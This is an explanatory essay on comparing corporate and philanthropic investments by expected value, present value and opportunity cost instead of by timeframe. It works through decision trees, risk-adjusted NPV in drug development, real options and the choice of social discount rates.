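# Comparing investments by expected return instead of by timeframe, in companies and in philanthropy

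## Expected return, present value and opportunity cost

Comparing investments by expected return means ranking the possible uses of money by what each is likely to yield, allowing for how probable the payoff is, when it arrives and what else the money could do. The method comes from economics and from decision analysis, which took shape in American universities in the 1960s. Companies can use it to choose among factories, research projects and acquisitions, and foundations can use it by measuring social benefit instead of profit. It is relevant to current disputes over how much companies should spend on artificial intelligence and whether donors concerned with AI should spend now or later.

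Organisations often sort their investments into "short-term" and "long-term" by the time between spending the money and receiving the payoff, and favour one or the other. These labels can hide the test that managers actually apply. Amazon's *Corporate governance*, a standing message to shareholders, stresses "the long term" from the first line. In it, the company's managers promise to put "the present value of future cash flows" ahead of good-looking accounts, and a payoff adds less to present value the further off it is. The leaders of Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, stopped using "near-termist" for one of its portfolios, partly because they felt the word gave an inaccurate impression. They renamed the portfolio "Global Health and Wellbeing", after the outcomes it aims at.

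### The terms

An investment's expected value is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a 90% chance of paying $12m and a 10% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of $10.8m. This is the average over many runs of the project, each of which pays either $12m or nothing. The expected return is the expected value relative to the cost.

Maximising expected money assumes that a dollar lost matters as much as a dollar gained. That is reasonable for a company with many modest projects, but much less so when one loss would leave the investor unable to invest again. Expected utility theory covers the general case by replacing money with a measure of how much each outcome matters to the person choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it is the prevailing theory of instrumental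 rationality (the choice of means to given ends), though aversion to risk is one of four major challenges to it.

The timing of a payoff affects its present value through the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future payoff is reduced to compare it with money today. Money in hand can earn a return, so at 8% a year, a payment of $1,080 next year is worth $1,000 now, and $1,000 in five years is worth $681. A lower rate reduces future payoffs less. For example, *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, includes a table in which £1,000 of inflation-adjusted benefits in year five is worth £842 today. Economists disagree about the right rate, especially for public projects.

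Net present value, or NPV, puts probability and date into one figure:

NPV = Σ [ p × payoff / (1 + r)^t ] − cost

Here p is the probability of a payoff, r is the discount rate, t is the number of years until the payoff arrives, and Σ means summing over every possible payoff. Costs in later years need discounting in the same way. If the NPV is above zero, the project should on average earn more than r on the money invested. The US Office of Management and Budget's 1992 *Circular No. A-94 Revised* made NPV the "standard criterion" for deciding whether a federal programme makes economic sense. A 2023 version replaced it until the office's director revoked that version and reinstated the 1992 text (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

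For a company, r is an opportunity cost, the return the same money would have earned in its best alternative use. Assets other than cash have opportunity costs too. British officials must leave sunk costs out of an appraisal, because no decision can change money already spent, but the UK government also tells them to consider what a building or machine they already own would be worth if they sold it or used it for something else.

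A company's shareholders and lenders also have other places to invest. The return they could get elsewhere at similar risk is the company's cost of capital, and a project that earns less leaves them worse off than if the company had never taken their money. Damodaran (2026), a finance professor at New York University, complains in *Data Update 5 for 2026* that some executives choose this figure by gut feeling, and insists that it is an opportunity cost that the market sets. The cost of capital is a weighted average of the costs of equity and debt. For American companies outside finance in January 2026, NYU Stern's *Cost of Equity and Capital (US)* (2026) puts equity at about 85% of funding, with shareholders requiring 8.37% a year, and debt at about 15%, costing 3.97% after tax. The weighted average is 7.72%. Industry figures range from 4.36% for general utilities to 10.66% for internet software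 companies.

The payback period is a much simpler measure. It is the time a project takes to earn back its cost. In an example from Saylor Academy's *The Payback Method*, a $1,000 outlay that returns $500 a year has a payback period of two years. A manager can work this out without choosing a discount rate or estimating a probability, which is presumably much of its appeal. The measure therefore leaves out the time value of money and risk, and it also ignores everything after the investor has recovered the cost, according to teaching notes from UBC Sauder (2020), a Canadian business school. The $1,000 outlay would have the same payback period whether it bought a machine that stopped working after two years or one that ran for twenty more.

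### Three projects at 8%

Suppose a company can put $10m into any of three projects and its cost of capital is 8%, close to the American average. Project S pays $12m in one year with probability 0.9. Project L pays $200m in ten years with probability 0.15. Project M is certain to pay $15m in fifteen years. A failed project pays nothing.

| Project | Horizon | Expected payoff | Present value at 8% | NPV after the $10m cost |
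|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 year | 0.9 × $12m = $10.8m | $10.0m | $0 |
| L | 10 years | 0.15 × $200m = $30m | $13.9m | +$3.9m |
| M | 15 years | 1 × $15m = $15m | $4.7m | −$5.3m |

A company that ranks by payback picks S, the only one of the three that could return its cost within a few years. A company that prefers long-term investments rejects S and then has no way to choose between L and M. If it held that longer is better, it would pick M, the worst of the three. NPV ranks L first, then S, then M.

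The reason is clearer if we compare S, L and M with what the $10m would have become at 8% elsewhere. In one year it would grow to $10.8m, exactly what S pays on average, so the company neither gains nor loses by choosing S. In ten years it would grow to $21.6m, compared with an expected $30m from L. In fifteen years it would grow to $31.7m, more than twice what M pays, so investors in M end up far behind even though they get their money back plus 50%. If the company has only $10m to spend, choosing S also has an opportunity cost, the $3.9m of value it would have gained from L.

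L comes out ahead only if its probability of success really is about 15%. Below roughly 11% its NPV is negative, and few people can reliably tell an 11% chance from a 15% one. Using a single rate of 8% is a simplification, because M's payoff is certain and should be discounted at a lower rate than a risky one. Damodaran puts the risk-free rate on dollars at around 4%, and at that rate M still loses about $1.7m. It would break even only at a rate of about 2.7%.

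### The date as one input

The example illustrates a narrow point, that the date of a payoff is one input to its value and should not be a separate test. The formula already discounts L for its ten-year wait, which cuts its value by more than half, from an expected $30m to $13.9m. A manager who then rejects L because ten years is too long counts the wait twice. A time limit also ignores the size of the payoff, so a five-year limit would exclude any payoff in year six, however large.

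None of this implies that long projects are better, since M is the longest of the three and the worst. Irving Fisher, an economist at Yale, disputed the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's claim that longer, more roundabout methods of production necessarily yield more. Fisher argued that at a positive interest rate nobody would choose a longer process unless it produced more, so the long processes that people actually adopt tend to be productive. Econlib's *Irving Fisher* summarises his reply as saying that the length itself contributes nothing. The same reasoning applies to celebrated long-term investments, which are also a selected group.

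Time still matters when comparing investments by expected return. Without discounting, M's $15m would beat S's $10.8m, and the company would lock up its money for fifteen years to earn less than 3% a year.

One objection to comparing investments by present value is that people and companies also need money at particular times, to pay wages and bills. Fisher (1930), in *The Theory of Interest*, answered it with the example of a landowner who can use a plot in three ways. Farming brings in $450 a year forever. Forestry brings in nothing for two years, after which the income rises to $500 a year from the fifth year on. Mining brings in $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year after that, until the mine is exhausted after ten years. At an interest rate of 5%, the present values are $9,000 for farming, $8,820 for forestry and $9,110 for mining.

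In Fisher's example, an owner who wants a steady income still does better to mine the land and lend out the surplus than to farm it. The owner keeps $455.50 of the first year's $2,000 and lends the remaining $1,544.50, then does the same with a smaller surplus each year. In years nine and ten, when the mine yields less than $455.50, the loans make up the difference. By the time the mine is empty, the owner has $9,110 out on loan, which at 5% pays $455.50 a year for ever, $5.50 more than farming would. The owner can therefore choose the most valuable use of the land regardless of when it pays, and lend or borrow to receive the money when they want it.

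The argument assumes that the owner can borrow and lend freely and without risk, an assumption Fisher himself called "a violent one". Someone whose whole wealth is a young forest, and who cannot borrow against it, must sell some of it to live. People called such owners "land poor". A start-up with a year of cash left and no willing lender is in a similar position, so how long a project takes matters to its founders as well as its expected return. Large companies with access to loan markets come much closer to meeting Fisher's assumption.

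Timing still matters in this example, because the best use of the land changes with the interest rate. Farming becomes the best use at 4.5%, and forestry at 4%, with a present value of $11,300 against $9,450 for mining. Higher rates favour quick returns over distant ones, so a change in rates is a sound reason for a company to shift towards shorter or longer projects. The NPV calculation already accounts for rates, so the company doesn't need a separate rule about timeframes.

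### From Fisher to decision analysis

Fisher's analysis of the landowner's choice assumed that every future income was known in advance. For risky investments, Fisher kept the rule of choosing the highest present value but added that the investor must use "probability and caution factors" to translate an uncertain income into present cash. This is close to the formula above, which uses p for probability and accounts for caution with a higher discount rate on riskier payoffs. It leaves open how a manager should estimate p for something that has never happened before.

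Howard Raiffa, a mathematician who accepted an offer from Harvard in 1957, found that most of the business school's teaching cases were real decisions full of uncertainty. Many statisticians of the time accepted only probabilities based on long-run frequencies, which don't exist for a new product launch. Raiffa and a colleague, Robert Schlaifer, argued that managers should express their own judgement as probabilities. Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis* that they and their students collected such estimates from working experts, many of them design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts cooperated but were overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true figure half the time contained it only about a third of the time. When people complained that nobody should build a logical structure on such poor inputs, the statistician Jimmy Savage answered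 that poor inputs were better than none.

Raiffa began teaching a graduate course called decision analysis in 1964, and learned much later that Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, had independently chosen the same name. According to *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a tribute in OR/MS Today by four former students and colleagues, a participant in a seminar for executives at General Electric asked Howard whether the material could help the company with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard said "Of course" and then spent the night wondering how. The name came later, as a label for applying the theory to problems of that size. By Raiffa's account, Howard's 1966 paper was the first to use it in print.

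## Building a probability-weighted estimate: decision trees, stages and the value of waiting

To turn a proposal into a single expected value, an analyst needs to know the possible outcomes, the probability and payoff of each, and the decisions the company can still make along the way. Decision analysts usually draw these as a tree.

### Drawing the tree and working backwards

A decision tree runs from left to right in order of time. At some forks the company chooses the branch, such as whether to build a pilot plant, and at others the branch depends on chance, such as whether the plant works. Each branch at a chance fork has a probability, and the probabilities at that fork add up to one. The end of each path shows what the company would gain or lose on that path, after subtracting everything it spent along the way.

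The analyst then works backwards from the ends of the tree. At a chance fork, they replace the branches with their probability-weighted average. At a decision fork, they keep only the most valuable branch. The value they reach at the start is the project's expected value. They have to settle later decisions first because the value of an earlier step, such as building a pilot plant, depends on what the company would do with the results.

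Finding the probabilities is harder than doing the arithmetic. An analyst can start with how often similar projects have succeeded, but must then adjust that rate for what is unusual about the current project. IQVIA, which sells data and research services to drug companies, warns against confusing success rates, which describe past projects, with probabilities of success, which are predictions about future ones.

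A tree makes this easier by splitting a vague question into narrower ones. A chemist can estimate how likely a compound is to work in patients, and someone in sales can estimate what it would earn if it did, without either needing a view on the whole project. But errors in the estimates multiply. A project that must pass four steps, each with a 70% chance, has a 24% chance of success. An expert who says 80% for each step will put the overall chance at 41%. Raiffa's experts were overconfident, so it makes sense to recalculate the tree with each probability set higher and lower to see whether the decision changes.

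### Why the most likely case misleads

Many business plans skip the decision tree and present one scenario, usually the most likely one. This works if good and bad surprises roughly cancel out, but fails when payoffs are skewed, meaning that outcomes stretch much further in one direction than the other.

Suppose a product costs $12m to launch and has a 60% chance of bringing in $5m, a 30% chance of $20m and a 10% chance of $100m. A manager who plans on the most likely case expects to lose $7m and cancels the launch. But the expected payoff is $19m (0.6 × $5m + 0.3 × $20m + 0.1 × $100m), so on average the launch makes $7m. More than half of the expected payoff comes from the 10% chance of $100m.

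Costs tend to be skewed upward, because a building can cost several times its budget but cannot cost less than nothing. If a plant has a 70% chance of costing $50m, a 20% chance of $80m and a 10% chance of $200m, its most likely cost is $50m but its expected cost is $71m. Planning around the most likely case would therefore understate this plant's expected cost, whereas it understated the product launch's expected profit.

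### A project in two stages

Decision trees are most useful when a company can learn something partway through a project and change course. For example, a project's first stage might cost $10m and have a 30% chance of success. If that stage succeeds, the company can spend another $50m for a 60% chance of earning $300m. This example ignores discounting.

The calculation works backwards from the second stage, which has an expected payoff of 0.6 × $300m = $180m and costs $50m, so reaching it is worth $130m. The company has a 30% chance of reaching it, and that chance is worth 0.3 × $130m = $39m. Subtracting the $10m cost of the first stage leaves an expected value of $29m.

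Now suppose the company must commit the whole $60m at the start. The chance of earning $300m is still 18% (0.3 × 0.6), so the expected payoff is $54m and the expected value is −$6m.

| What happens | Probability | Result if the company can stop | Result if it commits $60m |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage fails | 70% | −$10m | −$60m |
| First stage succeeds, second fails | 12% | −$60m | −$60m |
| Both stages succeed | 18% | +$240m | +$240m |
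| **Expected value** | | **+$29m** | **−$6m** |

The $35m difference is the $50m the company could save, multiplied by the 70% chance of saving it. The technology, market and odds are the same in both columns.

Being able to stop also makes the decision less sensitive to a bad estimate. If the company can stop, the first stage needs only about an 8% chance of success for the project to break even, compared with 33% if it can't. The project can therefore still be worth starting even if an expert's estimate of 30% is much too high.

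The +$29m estimate assumes that the company will stop after a failure. Managers who have already spent $10m and told the board that the project is promising may find reasons to continue. If they always continue, the project is worth −$6m instead. It therefore helps to decide in advance which result would end the project.

### Risk-adjusted NPV in drug development

Drug companies apply this reasoning routinely, because regulators divide drug development into stages that a drug can fail. Phase I trials mainly test safety and dosage in a small number of people. Phase II trials use a few dozen to a few hundred patients to test whether the drug works, and Phase III trials test this again in hundreds or thousands. A regulator then reviews the evidence.

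*Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology and Pharmaceuticals* (2025), a guide from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, describes risk-adjusted NPV (rNPV) as the industry's de facto valuation method. The analyst calculates NPV as usual, but first multiplies each year's costs and income by the chance that the project will get that far.

The guide works through an imaginary cystic fibrosis drug at the start of Phase I. Its chances of passing the three phases and the review are 60%, 40%, 80% and 90%, which multiply to a 17% chance of reaching the market. The trials and review cost $38m and the launch $50m, but the company pays for each later stage only if the drug passes the one before. The $24m Phase III trial, for example, has a 24% chance of going ahead, so its expected cost is $5.8m. Weighting every stage this way gives the $88m budget an expected cost of about $24m before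 discounting. With peak sales of $420m a year and a 10% discount rate, the rNPV is $70.45m, even though the drug has an 83% chance of never going on sale.

An analyst could instead account for the risk of failure by raising the discount rate without adjusting the cash flows. WIPO advises against this because readers can't tell how much of the reduction comes from risk and how much from the cost of capital. The higher rate also distorts comparisons between projects with different horizons. For a drug with a 17% chance of launching in year eight, a discount rate of about 37% gives the right value for a payoff in that year. But the 37% keeps compounding after launch, when the drug can no longer fail its trials, so it values income in year eighteen at about a ninth of what it is worth. A company that uses such a rate will reject long-lived products because of a risk that ended at launch.

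Real drugs succeed less often than this imaginary one. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), written for Citeline, a company that sells data on drug trials, analyses 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. The final column below is the product of the success rates of the remaining stages.

| Stage | Programmes that pass | Chance of approval on entering the stage |
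|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 14% |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 50% |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 92% |

With these averages, the rNPV in the cystic fibrosis example falls from $70m to about $23m. It stays positive because most of the failures happen before the company has spent much. The table also shows why a drug's value can jump after a good trial result. A programme that passes Phase II goes from a 14% chance of approval to about 50%, and the company has less left to spend on it.

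An industry-wide average is only a starting point, because approval rates vary by disease. In Citeline's data, 19.1% of blood-disease programmes that enter Phase I end in approval, compared with 4.7% in cancer and 4.5% in respiratory disease. The rate also depends on how analysts count. Citeline counts each combination of drug and disease separately, so a drug that fails in four diseases and wins approval in a fifth adds four failures and one success. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) criticise multiplying phase-to-phase rates as biased, and instead compare the number of drugs entering Phase I with the number that win approval.

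*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies going back to 1963 and found that roughly 80–91% of drugs entering clinical trials had failed. Because failure rates have long been high, the historical record is more useful as a guide. Several of the paper's authors work for groups that oppose animal experiments, so there is reason to be cautious about their explanation, which stresses the limits of animal testing. There is less reason to doubt the failure rates, which they took from other researchers' studies.

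Citeline's overall figure has fallen from 10.4% in an analysis published in 2014, partly because companies are using the right to stop. Chancellor finds that the Phase I success rate dropped from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, and attributes this to companies looking for early signs that a drug works instead of checking only its safety. They can then drop weak drugs before paying for larger trials, so a low success rate in Phase I may save money. Failures in Phase III are much more expensive, and the success rate there had also fallen below 50% by 2021–23, although IQVIA's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* (2025) reported that it improved in 2024.

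The most recent figures suggest a higher Phase I success rate for drugs developed with the help of AI. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed Phase I over the latest three years, a far higher share than among comparable programmes without AI. They did no better in Phase II, too few have finished Phase III to judge, and success rates for the whole industry did not change from the previous year. Raising only the Phase I figure in the table to 75% would lift the overall chance of approval from 6.7% to about 10.6%. Since the sample is small, an analyst should probably assume a smaller improvement.

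Financial assumptions can affect an estimate as much as the odds of success. *Financing repurposed drugs for rare diseases* values a drug for Rett syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, with a 23% chance of success and $90m in development costs. Its rNPV is $14.2m. With the science unchanged, a tax credit for research raises that to $18.6m, and a priority review voucher, which companies can sell or use to get a faster review by the US regulator, raises it to $46.4m.

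### How SmithKline Beecham chose its projects

In a large company, the people who know most about a project usually want it to get funding. SmithKline Beecham, a drug company that is now part of GSK, had this problem. An HSTalks lecture on the case describes the old process as adversarial, with each "project champion" pitching for money. *How SmithKline-Beecham Makes Better Resource-Allocation Decisions* (Sharpe and Keelin, 1998) describes how the company began experimenting in 1993 with ways to take the politics out of these decisions.

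According to R&D Today, a website run by a research-management charity, the new process required each team to submit four plans for its project instead of one. The four options were to continue the project as it stood, to widen its scope or speed it up with more money, to continue it with less money, and to close it while keeping as much as possible of what the team had learned.

With the help of colleagues and consultants from outside the project, the company then collected the same information about every project and used decision trees to value it. The trees gave an upper and a lower value instead of a single figure, and the selection panel debated these values until everyone was satisfied. The company began choosing between projects only after that. An independent group of internal consultants put together a portfolio and presented it to the panel, which could discuss it without reopening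 the valuations.

Asking for four plans matters because a single proposal with a good overall return can hide spending with a poor one. Suppose a team requests $20m for a project with an expected payoff of $50m, but a $10m version has an expected payoff of $42m. The second $10m adds only $8m to the expected payoff, which is less than it costs. The panel wouldn't learn this from the full proposal, and the team has little reason to mention it.

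According to R&D Today, staff accepted the valuations as fair, and the new portfolio was projected to bring a threefold improvement in return on assets. *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* (2013) cites Sharpe's claim that the process raised the expected value of the company's drug portfolio by $2.6bn, at a cost of several million dollars.

Both figures are forecasts from the company's own decision trees, so they show that the company expected the new portfolio to do better, not that it earned more. They are probably also too high, since a panel that picks the projects with the highest estimates will tend to pick some that were overestimated. According to the 2013 article, it is "very difficult to prove" that good portfolio management improves financial results. Still, the process cost so little relative to the portfolio that a tiny fraction of the projected gain would have paid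 for it. The case for separating valuation from advocacy also doesn't depend on the $2.6bn figure.

### Options to expand, abandon or wait

The right to stop after a failed first stage is a real option, meaning the right, but not the duty, to invest, expand, delay or abandon once the company knows more. An rNPV calculation already accounts for stopping when a trial fails, but it usually leaves out decisions that managers make for other reasons. In another version of the cystic fibrosis example, WIPO lets the forecast of peak sales drift up or down over the eight years of trials and review, ending anywhere between $85m and $2,080m. At the lower end, the company might do better to drop the drug even if it had passed every trial. WIPO therefore gives a value of zero to any branch that would lose money from that point on, which raises the value of the whole tree.

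Options to expand work the same way. In another example in the guide, a company builds a factory and can later spend $15m to increase its value by 40%. If the factory is worth $75m, expanding it adds $30m, so the company expands. If it is worth only $34m, expanding would add about $13m, which is less than the cost, so the company doesn't expand. A calculation that ignored this choice would undervalue the factory.

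Traders value financial options with formulas such as Black–Scholes, but these assume that traders can copy the option's payoff by buying and selling other assets. WIPO points out that this is rarely possible for something like a drug project. It recommends using a decision tree with estimated probabilities and the company's normal discount rate.

Ordinary NPV can also overvalue investing if it ignores the option to wait. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 book on how firms decide when to invest, Dixit and Pindyck give the example of a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal odds, and stay there. The discount rate is 10%, and the company cannot recover the cost of the factory once it is built.

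If the company builds now, it receives $200 immediately and an average of $200 in every later year. Together, these payments are worth $2,200 today. Subtracting the cost leaves an NPV of $600, so under the usual rule the company would build.

If it waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price rises. There is a 50% chance that the price rises, which would make the factory worth $3,300 next year, $1,700 more than it costs. Discounted by a year, the expected gain is 0.5 × $1,700 / 1.1 = $773, which is $173 more than the gain from building now.

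The $173 is the net gain from waiting. The company gives up the first year's $200, but gains $145 by paying the $1,600 a year later and another $227 by not building if the price falls, since the factory would then be worth only $1,100. If the company had to build now or never, it should still build.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) uses the same factory at half the scale and describes the value of waiting as a cost of investing now. In the larger example, a company that builds today spends $1,600 and gives up an option worth $773, for a total cost of $2,373, which is more than the factory's $2,200 value. NPV still gives the right answer if the analyst compares building now with building later, rather than with doing nothing.

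Waiting is worth more than building now only if the investment is hard to reverse. If the company could sell the factory for the full $1,600 after a year, building now would be worth about $827, more than waiting. Pindyck's example is a steel plant, which can only make steel, so its resale value falls when the steel market is weak, just when its owner would want to sell. Companies building AI data centres have to consider how much of their spending they could recover.

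For waiting to add value, what the company expects to learn must also be able to change its decision. Suppose the price will move to $250 or $150 instead. The average is still $200, and building now is still worth $600. But even at $150 the factory is worth slightly more than it costs, so the company would build in either case. Waiting would only delay the profits, lowering the value to about $545. Managers who want to wait should therefore be able to name a result that would make them cancel, rather than cite uncertainty alone.

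### When waiting loses

Waiting can lose a company more than the information is worth, for example if a rival enters the market first. If a competitor has more than about a 22% chance of taking the whole market during the year, the expected value of waiting falls from $773 to below the $600 from building now. Pindyck notes that a company cannot wait long, or at all, when the market is only large enough for one firm or when a patent or mineral lease is about to expire.

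By waiting, the company also loses whatever the project would have earned in the meantime, which is $200 in the widget example. If the first year's income were more than about $373, with everything else unchanged, the company should build immediately. Building now is also better if the factory costs less than about $1,283, because the company has less to lose if the price falls. Donors deciding whether to give now or later must similarly weigh what they would learn by waiting against the good they would forgo.

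Waiting does not always produce information. A company can learn the price of widgets by waiting, because the price changes whether or not it builds a factory. But a drug company has to pay for a trial to learn whether a compound works. Similarly, the company in the two-stage project learns whether the technology works only by spending the first $10m. Waiting a year at a 10% discount rate would reduce the project's value from $29m to about $26m without reducing the company's uncertainty.

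Many projects combine the two kinds of uncertainty. A company may need to build a pilot plant to learn whether a process works, then wait to see how the product's price changes before building the full-size plant. Majd and Pindyck studied projects that firms build in stages and found that, even with moderate uncertainty about the finished project's value, a simple NPV rule could lead to "gross over-investment". For the $60m project, committing everything at the start turned an expected gain of $29m into an expected loss of $6m. A company in this position should usually start soon but on a small scale, and delay the largest irreversible payments while it is still learning things that could lead it to cancel them.

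## Putting payoffs at different dates on one scale

Decision trees account for the probability and size of a payoff, but the analyst still has to choose a discount rate. That rate usually combines several reasons for valuing a later payoff less than an earlier one. Some of these reasons apply to a company but not to a foundation, and some have little to do with how far off the payoff is.

### Why later payoffs are worth less

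One reason to discount is the opportunity cost of tying up money, which both companies and foundations face. When a foundation makes a grant from its endowment, it gives up the returns that money could have earned, which is why donors disagree about whether to give now or invest and give later.

Investors want a higher return for bearing some kinds of risk but not others. A shareholder with stakes in fifty drug companies can largely ignore the chance that one drug fails, because the failures and successes roughly average out. But they can't avoid a recession, which hurts most of their investments at once. Economists call exposure to these shared swings systematic risk. It is the main reason American shareholders require about 8.4% a year when the risk-free rate is around 4%.

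Growing wealth is another reason to discount. If people become richer, an extra pound will matter less to them later than it does now. Governments often estimate this effect with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and economist:

r = δ + μg + L

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. δ is pure impatience, and L is an allowance for catastrophes and other risks. For many years the UK Treasury used 0.5% for δ, 1 for μ, 2% for g and 1% for L, which give a discount rate of 3.5%.

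*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the Treasury commissioned, recommended reducing g to 1.5% and raising μ to 1.25. At that value of μ, an extra pound counts about 2.4 times as much for someone with half another person's income. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, people will be about twice as rich in fifty years, and an extra pound will matter to them about as much as 39p does to people today, even with no discount for impatience.

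Growing wealth is a weaker reason to discount health benefits, because another year of life does not obviously matter less to someone who is rich. For this reason the Treasury discounted health at a separate rate of 1.5%. Freeman and Groom would instead convert health gains into money, at a value that rises as people get richer, and then apply the standard rate. If that value rises by 2% a year, a standard rate of 3.5% gives almost the same result as the separate 1.5% rate. A foundation that pays for vaccines therefore has less reason to discount for growing wealth than one that gives people cash.

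A payoff may also never arrive. If that risk recurs every year, a higher discount rate accounts for it correctly. Suppose a government has a 3% chance of seizing a mine each year. The chance that the owner still has the mine shrinks by 3% a year, so an owner who would otherwise discount at 8% can use about 11.3%. A one-time risk, such as the failure of a clinical trial, has to be included in the probability of the payoff instead.

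Pure impatience means valuing a benefit less just because it comes later, even if it is certain to arrive and the recipient will be no richer by then.

| Reason to discount | For a company | For a foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Return available elsewhere | Part of the cost of capital | Applies if it could invest the money and spend it later |
| Systematic risk | Part of the cost of capital | Depends on whether the project helps most in good times or bad |
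| Growing wealth | Market interest rates already reflect it | Applies to money, less clearly to health |
| Payoff may never arrive | Belongs in the probabilities, unless the danger recurs yearly | The same |
| Pure impatience | Market interest rates already reflect it | Disputed |

A company does not need Ramsey's formula. The interest rates savers accept already reflect their impatience and their expectations of growth, so a company that added either to its cost of capital would count it twice.

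It can be a mistake for a foundation to copy companies' cost of capital, particularly because their risks can differ. Most companies earn more when the economy is doing well, whereas a pandemic preparedness programme pays off when people most need help. Freeman and Groom recommend a rate of 1.5% for public projects of this kind, half their standard rate of 3%. A benefit of £1,000 in thirty years is worth £412 today at 3% and £640 at 1.5%.

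### Whether the date itself matters

People are entitled to enjoy their own money sooner if they prefer. Foundations and governments mostly make decisions for others, including people not yet born, so it is much less clear that they may give benefits less weight because they come later.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Three years earlier, he had applied a discount himself, telling a Cambridge discussion society that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

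Cowen and Parfit (1992) argued in *Against the Social Discount Rate* that most supposed reasons for caring less about the future are really about something else, such as uncertainty or the wealth of later generations. These factors are only roughly correlated with time, so an analyst should account for each directly. Cowen and Parfit thought the date itself had no moral importance. Even at the Treasury's 0.5% rate, one death today would count for as much as twelve deaths 500 years from now.

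The best-known reply is that giving all generations equal weight would require enormous sacrifices. *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (Arrow, 1999) developed this argument from earlier work by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. If investments earn a constant return forever and δ is zero, the best policy in a simple model is to save 1/μ of all income. That is about 67% if μ is 1.5 and 80% if μ is 1.25. No society saves nearly that much. Arrow concluded that people may reasonably give some priority to themselves and their own generation.

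This seems a better argument for limiting what the present generation owes than for thinking that later lives matter less. A donor could accept that nobody has to give away 80% of their income and still count present and future benefits equally when choosing where to give. The 80% figure also depends on the model, and the case for sacrificing so much is weaker if technology will make later generations richer anyway.

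Climate economists have argued over the same parameter. Stern (2007), in *The Economics of Climate Change*, set δ at 0.1% a year, solely to account for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, objected that Stern's assumptions didn't fit observed interest rates and saving, and used 1.5%. Wellbeing a century from now keeps about 90% of its weight at 0.1% and about 23% at 1.5%. Nordhaus's evidence helps predict how economies behave, but it is less relevant to a foundation, because how people save for themselves and their families is weak evidence of how much a donor should value strangers.

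For most grants the dispute has little practical effect. A δ of 0.5% reduces a benefit ten years away by 5%, which is well within the error of almost any estimate of social benefit, but it reduces a benefit 125 years away by 46%. Freeman and Groom found little good evidence on the right value and kept 0.5%, while acknowledging that some views of welfare imply zero. For projects that affect several generations, they suggest also publishing the undiscounted benefits, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

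### When a higher rate stands in for failure

If an analyst raises the discount rate to cover the chance of failure, the extra discount keeps compounding after the risk has passed, as it did for the drug after launch. The size of the distortion depends on when the payoff arrives. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of failing in its first year and is certain to pay if it survives. The analyst should multiply the payoff by 0.5, whatever its date, and then discount it at the usual rate, say 8%.

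A manager who leaves out the 0.5 factor for risk and discounts at 20% instead of 8% is multiplying the value at 8% by (1.08/1.20)^t, or 0.9^t, which is 0.90 for a payoff after one year, 0.50 after about 6.6 years and 0.12 after twenty. The correct factor is 0.5 at every date, so the manager overvalues payoffs that arrive sooner than about 6.6 years and undervalues later ones, even though the risk is the same.

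This can lead a company to err in either direction. Suppose two projects each cost $12m today and have a 50% chance of failing in the first year. If they survive, one pays $24m in year two and the other pays $100m in year fifteen.

| Project | NPV with a 50% chance of failure, at 8% | NPV if the manager uses 20% instead |
|---|---|---|
| $24m in year 2 | −$1.7m | +$4.7m |
| $100m in year 15 | +$3.8m | −$5.5m |

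The manager accepts the project that loses money on average and rejects the one that makes money. No single rate would value both projects correctly, because the first needs a rate of about 53% and the second about 13%. A company that wants to be cautious about failure would do better to lower its estimate of the probability of success. Many firms set a hurdle rate above their cost of capital. If they do this to account for the chance of failure, they create the same bias against distant payoffs.

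The UK government once openly made a version of this mistake. In 1980 the Treasury thought 5% was the right discount rate for public projects, but departments agreed to use 7% because officials tended to overestimate benefits and underestimate costs. The Treasury removed the extra two percentage points in 1982, according to the technical annexes by Freeman and Groom.

Those two points reduced the value of benefits in year five by about 9% and in year thirty by about 43%. They did not correct for underestimated construction costs in the first year, because money spent immediately is not discounted. If officials overestimated benefits by a similar percentage at every date, cutting the benefit estimates and raising the cost estimates would have worked better.

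### Certainty equivalents

The same difficulty affects the extra return investors require for systematic risk, although here a higher rate is sometimes right. Robichek and Myers (1966), in *Conceptual Problems in the Use of Risk-Adjusted Discount Rates*, pointed out that a single risk-adjusted rate combines an allowance for waiting with one for risk. If the rate is constant, the allowance for risk compounds each year, whether or not the payoff's risk grows that way.

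An analyst can adjust for risk and time separately by using certainty equivalents. A payoff's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum, paid on the same date, that investors would value as highly as the risky payoff. The analyst replaces the expected payoff with its certainty equivalent, then discounts that at the risk-free rate. Suppose a project has an expected payoff of $100m in ten years, and investors would be equally happy with a guaranteed $80m then. At a risk-free rate of 4%, the payoff is worth about $54m today.

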